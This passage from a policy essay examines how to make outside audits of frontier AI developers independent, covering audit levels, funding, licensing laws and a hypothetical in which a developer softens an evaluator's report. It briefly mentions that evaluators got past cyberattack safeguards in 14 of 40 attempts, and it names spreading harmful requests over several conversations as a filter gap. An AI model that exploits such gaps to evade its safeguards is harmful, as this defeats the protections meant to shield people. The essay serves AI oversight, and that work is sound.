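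| 3, high | Years | Any system, process or decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and sites, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, but they guessed that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year.

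Under the proposed independence rules, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit and would observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Everyone involved would disclose financial ties. An audit firm would also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet in such a small industry. An evaluator paid equally by six developers would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each.

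Brundage and colleagues think that letting developers pay their own auditors invites rubber-stamping, but they do not choose a replacement. They suggest that insurers or business customers could pay instead, or that the money could come from a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a good incentive to want accurate audits because they pay when something goes wrong, but that incentive is weaker for disasters that their policies exclude or that would bankrupt them. The proposal requires someone other than the developer to pay only at level 3 and above, so developers could keep paying for audits at levels 1 and 2, the two that are feasible now.

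They also propose a nonprofit to audit the auditors, modelled on the American accounting board. It would set standards subject to government approval, accredit auditors, and fine or expel those who do bad work. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results.

### A minimum standard and a clearinghouse

METR, AVERI, RAND, Transluce and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise it as requiring at least open-ended access to query the model, enough time and computing power to explore, and evaluator control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that payment must not depend on the result, and that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

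AEF-1 is voluntary, and AVERI staff helped to write it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". It also covers only one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition and still not get access to the developer's next model. The disclosures are useful, but Cain and colleagues' experiment with coin jars is a reason not to rely on them.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The package that worked in Gujarat also included assignment and central payment. But Gujarat's plants had to be audited, whereas a developer expecting a bad result could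 stay out of this scheme.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. They conclude that the government should oversee private auditors instead of relying on its own agencies for neutral testing. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who could direct it could influence which auditor examined which developer.

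Another proposal, from Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, is for developers to pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together to provide the first money. Developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but an evaluator that offended several developers might still worry about its funding. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests keeping companies off evaluators' boards and mixing money from companies, governments and donors so that no single funder is indispensable.

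### Licensed verifiers

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state licence for private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. OpenAI also supported it (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

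*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier and how to suspend verifiers that fall short. A verifier must be independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. The company may still pay the verifier at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. This forbids a company from paying for a good report, but a verifier may still want to please the company in order to be hired again. Developers are also not required to hire a verifier.

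The final law is safer than earlier drafts because it gives developers no immunity, but weaker because it has no state commission to set standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an original bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm from a model that a private body had certified. That would have made a lenient certificate extremely valuable to them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a later version in which a state commission would write a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard. Under the enacted law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

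From 2029, a companion law allows only auditors on a state register to audit compliance with California's AI rules. Registered auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions also required a 12-month wait between working for a company and auditing it, in either order, but CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not mention a wait in its summary of the final version. The METR employee who discussed a job with Anthropic during the November assessment would have broken the rule against negotiating jobs if it had applied to that work.

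Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028, Kalkar and colleagues report. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law does not specify who designates them. Financial independence is hard to reconcile with a developer paying for its own audit, so much will depend on how the state interprets the requirement.

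| Proposal or law | Main backers | Who chooses the evaluator | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels, with an auditor of auditors | AVERI and co-authors | Undecided | Proposal |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Not its subject | Voluntary standard |
| Clearinghouse | Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Proposal to Congress |
| California SB 813 | Fathom, OpenAI | The developer | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
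| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Not specified | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Members of both parties in Congress | Not settled; the Commerce Department would license evaluators | Bill, with assessments every six months |

### One draft report and one missing memo

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator three weeks with an unreleased model. The evaluator tries 40 ways of getting past the safeguards against cyberattacks, and 14 of them work. In its draft report, the evaluator writes that the safeguards "failed in 14 of 40 attempts and are not reliable".

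The developer asks to see the draft. It replies that two of the successful attempts involved an outdated filter and suggests a new sentence, "the safeguards were effective in most attempts". The evaluator has tested only single conversations, and the developer does not mention an internal memo in which its security staff warned that the filter misses harmful requests spread over several conversations.

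The point about the old filter belongs in a factual-accuracy check. If the developer's records support it, the evaluator should drop those two attempts, which leaves 12 successes in 38. The suggested sentence is harder to deal with because it is also true. The safeguards did hold in the other 26 attempts. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and accepting the sentence would replace the evaluator's judgement with the developer's.

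Under today's terms, the contract might give the developer approval over the whole text or only the right to remove confidential details. The evaluator can refuse the sentence in either case, but it knows the developer will decide whether it gets access to the next model. The memo probably stays hidden, because the evaluator does not know it exists, and Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit of this kind cannot detect intentional concealment. A few days later the developer releases the model, and the public may read that the safeguards were effective in most attempts.

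The evaluator could also keep a log of communications, like the one the Royal Commission recommended for Australia's Ombudsman, and record in it who proposed the sentence and why the evaluator agreed. Readers would learn of the change only if the evaluator also published a list of changes made at the developer's request, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Few evaluators would want to publish this entry. The list would have to include requests made by telephone, but the evaluator could describe a deletion in general terms if the details would help an attacker. The list would not show where an evaluator had softened its own draft in advance to avoid an argument.

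A duty to assist, like the one Australian officials now owe the Ombudsman, might lead the developer to disclose the memo. The duty would have to be a legal requirement or a licence condition, perhaps with a named executive signing a statement that the company has handed over every internal finding it knows to be relevant.

The evaluator also needs its own ways to find documents in case the executive lies. Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of records and protected channels for employees. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators file a plan before testing, listing the evidence they need. If the plan included all internal tests of the filter, the evaluator could more easily notice that the memo was missing. An arbitrator would make the final decision on disputed requests, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a developer could not improve its result by withholding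 evidence.

Pooled funding would end this developer's direct payments to the evaluator, though it would not uncover the memo. The pool should also cover computing. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The total cost looks manageable. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, one level 2 audit and four level 1 audits a year for each of ten developers would cost about $28 million, less than half of what METR raised in six months. For pooled funding to make the evaluator more independent, though, someone other than the developer would also have to assign the work.

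A right to publish would let the evaluator keep its own wording and print the developer's next to it as a response. The developer could ask the arbitrator to remove technical details, but not the conclusion. This right would do little to protect the evaluator if the developer could decline to renew its contract, so it depends on a law like the one in Illinois that requires some audit.

If all five safeguards worked, the published report would show that 12 of 38 attempts succeeded and that the developer's own staff had found a further weakness. The developer could still release the model, because none of the safeguards lets the evaluator block a release.

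### When the government wants the result changed

The same design needs additions if the pressure comes from ministers. Suppose the evaluator is a government institute, and a minister has just announced that this model will answer the public's questions about benefits. The minister's office asks the institute to soften the finding or keep it secret until the government has signed the contract. Pooled funding from developers does not help if the minister can dismiss the institute's director.

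A director with a fixed term, removable only for misconduct or incapacity, could refuse government demands without being dismissed for it. This protection may be hard to provide in the United States. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of an independent commission, and the White House removed one director of CAISSI's predecessor after four days. The government would find it harder to use dismissal to control an evaluator outside the executive branch, such as a nonprofit with a government licence, but it could still threaten to revoke the licence.

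The institute also needs a budget that the minister cannot cut in response to its findings. A levy on developers, set by statute for several years, would provide one, as long as neither the developers nor the minister could change the rate for that reason. The published list of changes should also cover ministers' requests.

Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, for a stated reason and a fixed period. But the institute would still say publicly that it had tested the model, publish its overall conclusion, and note that officials had withheld the rest. A legislative committee with security clearance would receive the full text. SB 813 includes part of this idea by requiring verifiers to report every year to California's legislature as well as to the state agency, and to describe and justify anything they remove from those reports. However, the reports cover the verifiers'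 methods, governance and funding, not their findings about particular models.

A second evaluator would make suppression less useful. If a private organisation or another country's institute had tested the same model, the minister could delay only one of the two reports. The evaluators would need permission to compare results, because confidentiality terms may forbid it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having several governments appoint and remove the board members of the body that audits the auditors. This would make it hard for any one government to capture the body. But a government that describes AI as a race it intends to win may be unwilling to let other countries help choose that board.

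### Scarce experts, secrets and deadlines

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised organisations had a few hundred full-time employees between them. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who know the most.

Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that such a small pool could become an intellectual "monoculture". A second evaluator from the same pool might then repeat the first one's mistake.

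Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees of developers to work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties, and would train academics to join audits. Both are reasonable compromises. The Next Web also reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, which suggests that governments can find experts if they try. Large professional firms could supply more staff, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. But a firm that also hopes to sell developers other services has the conflict of interest that troubled accounting.

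Security is a more serious objection for some evaluators than for others. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts who have access to classified systems. That makes sense for tests that rely on classified intelligence about foreign hackers, but the argument is weaker for checks on whether a developer followed its own release procedure, which require confidentiality but not access to state secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and publish a short statement of the scope, result and limitations. Technical methods of protecting confidential information are less advanced. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one that hides the model from the test's owner and the test from the model's owner, but only on small systems that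 were not in use.

Audits also take time. In the example, testing the weakness described in the memo might take another week, and the developer would have a commercial reason not to wait. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the delay by reviewing things that change slowly, such as how a company makes release decisions, once or twice a year. New models and serious incidents would trigger shorter reviews, and automated monitoring would look for changes in between. An evaluator that already knew the company could then spend its three weeks on the model. If time still ran out, the evaluator should list the unfinished tests in its report, and the developer would have to decide publicly whether to release the model anyway.

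### Refusal, and capture of the new body

A developer can respond to stricter terms by refusing access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) endorses outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with its members. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when they are refused access without good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. They also want governments to buy AI only from audited companies. Neither measure would have much effect on a developer that wants no audit and sells nothing to the state, so only a legal requirement would be enough in that case.

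OpenAI says it wants mandatory national requirements. CIO Dive reports that the company called California's laws a step in the right direction but would prefer Congress to require the assessments. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that the rules OpenAI supports describe what large developers already do, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Illinois limits compulsory audits to the largest developers, which answers much of this objection.

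Developers can also gain influence over what evaluators look for, even when evaluators control their own money, evidence and wording. Kalkar and colleagues note that most of the new laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, they write, the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A system that wrongly refused benefits to thousands of people would not meet that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that work on evaluating AI in everyday use, so they would benefit from a broader remit, but Robodebt supports their point.

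The body that licenses or assigns evaluators could itself be captured. In California, the working groups that help to identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the state must consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate". The reformers are also closely connected. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, helps to fund AVERI, as does a company that insures AI risks. Brundage's co-authors include one Fathom employee and staff from the insurer. AVERI discloses its donors and says that none provides most of its money. The reformers may share the same blind spots, though these links are not evidence of bad faith.

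Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both AI and auditing significant representation on the oversight board, and fund it from several sources. The board should also publish which evaluator it assigned to each developer and what the evaluator concluded, so that outsiders could see whether lenient evaluators were getting more work. A legislature could then have someone else repeat a sample of the audits and publish how the results differed, as New York's comptroller did with the city's inspectors.
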